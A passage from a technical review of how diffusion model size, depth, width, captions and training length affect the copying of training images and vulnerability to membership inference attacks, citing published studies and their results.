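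One of Zhai and colleagues' tests of possible defences also separates the two questions. Before fine-tuning on COCO, they shuffled half of the image-caption pairs. CLiD's AUC fell from 0.961 to 0.674, and it caught only 0.15% of members at 1% FPR. The model still trained on every picture equally often, but the shuffled half no longer had their original captions. Gu and colleagues' experiments with random labels suggest that such a model could memorise its pictures just as well with the wrong captions. By contrast, when ChatGPT rephrased the captions before training, CLiD still caught 55.7% of members, so an approximate caption is often enough for an attacker when the model has trained on the pair many times.

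A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same pictures for the same number of passes, one with true captions and one with empty captions, and then run the strongest available attack on each. The copy with empty captions would still start from weights trained with text, so a truly unconditional model would have to be trained from scratch. Somepalli and colleagues came close to this design when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with "An image" as every caption, but they measured copying, not membership.

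## Making the denoising network deeper or wider

The size of the denoising network also affects how much a model copies, so a comparison of models with and without text is fair only if their networks match. Gu and colleagues varied the size of unconditional CIFAR-10 models by adding residual blocks at each resolution to make the network deeper and adding channels to its layers to make it wider.

Doubling the number of channels in the denoising network quadruples its size, while doubling the number of blocks roughly doubles it. Width has the larger effect because a 3×3 convolution, the main operation in a residual block, has 9 × c_in × c_out weights, where c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels. The convolution has about 590,000 weights with 256 channels on both sides and 3.7 million with 640.

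### Copying by depth and by width

Gu and colleagues' base network has two blocks per resolution and a width setting of 128, which gives it 256 channels at every resolution. They trained every network for 40,000 passes over the data and estimated its EMM, the largest training set size at which at least 90% of the network's outputs are copies of training examples.

| Blocks per resolution | Width setting | Parameters | EMM |
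|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | about 35 million (estimated from the widest network) | about 1,100 images |
| 12 | 128 | 138 million | 1,000 to 2,000 images |
| 2 | 320 | 219 million | about 5,000 images |

With 2,000 training images, the share of generated images that were copies rose at every step as the width setting increased from 64 to 256, both in networks with two blocks and in those with four.

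At a width setting of 128, EMM rose as the number of blocks increased from two to six, then fell as more were added. The 12-block network has about four times as many parameters as the base network, but its EMM is less than twice as large.

Gu and colleagues warn that networks with more than 12 blocks may fail to train. They don't use this to explain why copying fell after six blocks, but it is a plausible reason, because a network that is harder to train would end up further from the best possible denoiser, which only copies training data. The results at a width setting of 256 also suggest erratic training, since the share of copies rose and fell several times as the number of blocks increased.

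Random variation between runs could produce the same pattern, since the researchers trained most configurations only once. Their repeat runs differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, but these runs used the base network, and deep networks may vary more.

Their image-quality scores can't show whether a deep network learned to generalise or trained badly. They computed FID against the training images, so copying improves the score, and either network would score worse than one that copied. The loss on held-out images would tell the two cases apart.

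### One shortcut is enough

A deeper U-Net also has more skip connections, the shortcuts between its two halves. Gu and colleagues' networks have 3(n + 1) of them, where n is the number of blocks per resolution, so going from two blocks to 12 raises the count from 9 to 39. Their depth experiment therefore changed both the depth and the number of skip connections.

The number of skip connections probably matters little. With 1,000 training images, over 90% of the base network's outputs were copies, and this was still true with a single skip connection, as long as it was at the highest resolution, 32×32. When the researchers chose the one remaining connection at random, the share of copies ranged from almost zero to over 90%. In a separate test, they deleted connections, and the share fell below 90% only when they deleted all three at 32×32.

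This may be because the one-third rule compares pixels. Without a skip connection at full resolution, the network has to rebuild fine detail from a compressed version of the image. It could then produce a blurred version of a training picture that doesn't qualify as a copy under the rule.

Other design choices matter as much as size, and networks of similar size can copy training images at very different rates even without captions. NCSN++, a related U-Net design, copied in only about 45% of its outputs when trained on the same 1,000 images. Replacing the base network's usual positional encoding of the timestep with random Fourier features also reduced copying considerably.

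### Larger networks reach copying sooner

In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann found that the generalisation gap, the extra error on unseen images relative to training images, grows with larger models, longer training and smaller datasets. They compared published models of several sizes on ImageNet but did not separate depth from width, and all the models received class labels.

In larger models, the images predicted partway through sampling were closer to training images than to held-out ones by a wider margin. Their similarity to held-out images did not fall, however, so the larger models were getting better at imitating both groups.

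Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how size interacts with training time. They trained unconditional U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 grey 32×32 celebrity faces and tracked image quality and copying throughout. Image quality stopped improving at a time τ_gen, and copies began to appear at a later time τ_mem. With training set size n and base width W,

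τ_gen ∝ 1/W and τ_mem ∝ n/W

A wider network therefore reaches both points sooner. In the middle-sized network, copying began after about 300 training steps per image in the dataset. Applying the scaling rules to this figure gives these approximate step counts:

| Base width | Parameters | Good images | First copies, 1,024 images | First copies, 4,096 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 190,000 | 610,000 | 2.5 million |
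| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 | 310,000 | 1.2 million |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 | 150,000 | 610,000 |

When trained on 4,096 images for 800,000 steps, the wider of the two larger networks copies training images and the narrower one doesn't. This apparent effect of size depends on how long training lasts, because neither network copies if training stops soon after its images become good. Both need about 13 times as many steps to start copying as to produce good images.

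Gu and colleagues trained every network for the same number of passes over the training data, so a wide network may have copied more partly because it was further along in its training. Similarly, a very deep network may have copied less because it learned more slowly, although Bonnaire and colleagues did not vary depth.

Above some dataset size, a network of a given size can't represent every training image and won't copy them, however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues expect this threshold to be higher for larger networks, but they tested only networks with 1 to 16 million parameters.

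### Stopping a very large network early

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, tested early stopping on a network of about 500 million parameters, more than twice the size of Gu and colleagues' largest. They trained it on CIFAR-10 subsets of 2,048 to 16,384 images for 262,144 steps. By the end, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest subset and 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped the run on 16,384 images just as the training and validation losses began to separate, the model produced no copies and reached its best FID, 5.4. They computed this FID against all of CIFAR-10, so copying a small subset would not have improved it.

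In another test, two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity faces generated nearly identical images from the same noise until copying began, after which each drifted towards its own training set. Before that point, what the models had learned depended very little on which faces they had trained on.

Favero and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified network in which each pattern in the data has its own learning speed. To copy, the network must learn a small correction around every training image that pulls nearby noisy images towards it. Each of the P images supplies only 1/P of the training signal, so the speed of learning its correction is proportional to σ^ν / P, and

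τ_mem ≳ P / σ^ν

Here σ is the noise level and ν depends on the type of network. The general shape of the data doesn't get harder to learn as P grows, so with a larger dataset the model starts copying later but produces good images just as early.

Both teams found that the delay depends on the number of training steps, not on how often the model trains on each picture. Even when they used the whole dataset in every step, copying started later for larger datasets. Two models that have made the same number of passes over their data can therefore be at different stages.

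The rule also held when Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on captioned LAION pictures, so early stopping can help text-to-image models too. The best stopping time probably depends on the captions, though, and one chosen for an unconditional model could be far too late for a model with specific captions. When Gu and colleagues trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with unique labels, more than 90% of the model's outputs were copies within 8,000 passes over the data, while the unlabelled model stayed well below that level throughout 40,000 passes.

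A model that produces no copies may still have stored specific training images. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used repeated noising and denoising, the technique Sharma and Martiniani applied to Stable Diffusion. For one model trained on celebrity faces, 0.1% of ordinary samples were copies, but 500 cycles raised the share above 30%. Cycling also recovered training images from models whose ordinary samples contained none. Some of the images the process settled on matched no training image, especially early in training, so a stable image alone does not prove memorisation.

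Bonnaire and colleagues also found that training and test losses separate some time before the first copies appear. A developer who wants to prevent membership inference should therefore stop training when the losses separate.

### Does a deeper network leak membership more?

Published studies of membership attacks don't seem to have varied depth alone, or depth and text together. Kim and Lee's experiments with portrait thumbnails come closest. They varied both network size and the detail of the condition, but measured copying rather than membership.

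Loss-based attacks exploit the generalisation gap, which grows with model size. This is indirect evidence that a larger network trained for the same time is easier to attack.

How much easier the attack becomes depends on how widely the losses vary within each group. Suppose the losses are normally distributed in both groups, with an average of 0.010 for members and 0.013 for non-members, a relative gap of 0.3. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.005, the AUC is about 0.66, and if it is 0.001, the AUC is about 0.98. The gap also doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

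To test which layers an attack needs, Pang and colleagues added layers to their gradient attack one group at a time, starting from the top of the network. The share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose as they added layers and peaked with the top 80%. This held for both their unconditional models and their text-conditional Imagen.

The membership signal is therefore spread over much of the network in both kinds of model. The remaining 20% of layers might still hold signal that only repeats what the others provide, so the experiment doesn't rule that out. It also can't rank individual layers, since each test included all the layers from the previous one.

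### Depth, denoising steps and the place where text enters

The number of denoising steps is separate from network depth. A 50-step sampler without guidance runs the whole network 50 times. Adding steps makes sampling take longer but adds no weights.

The number of diffusion steps can still affect membership attacks, although this is not evidence about deeper networks. When Pang and colleagues raised the number of noise levels used in training to 2,000, the accuracy of their attack fell by nearly 10%. They suggest that the model converged more slowly and so overfitted less. *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* reports that the number of sampling steps also affects a model's resistance to attack.

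Hintersdorf and colleagues' work on neurons in the cross-attention layers, where text enters the network, shows where the caption acts but doesn't show whether a deeper network would copy more. Cross-attention also makes networks harder to compare by size, because it adds far more weights than the single label layer in Gu and colleagues' conditional models.

### Diffusion transformers

Membership attacks also work on diffusion transformers. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained one on 25,000 ImageNet images for 1,400 epochs and held out another 25,000 as non-members.

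| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC with frequency correction | TPR at 1% FPR with frequency correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.784 | 6.0% | 0.837 | 12.4% |
| SecMI | 0.840 | 11.9% | 0.888 | 20.9% |
| PIA | 0.805 | 12.8% | 0.864 | 18.8% |

The correction is the paper's own addition to each attack. Without it, SecMI identified about as many members as the 9% to 13% it found in Duan and colleagues' tests on unconditional U-Nets. The datasets and training lengths differ, so the similar results don't show that the two designs leak equally.

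*Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (2024) attacked a transformer trained on 100,000 ImageNet images, using only a service that returns variations of an image. The attack requested ten variations of each candidate image, averaged them, and used the average to judge whether the candidate was in the training data. These two studies each used a single size of transformer, so neither can show whether adding layers increases the leak.
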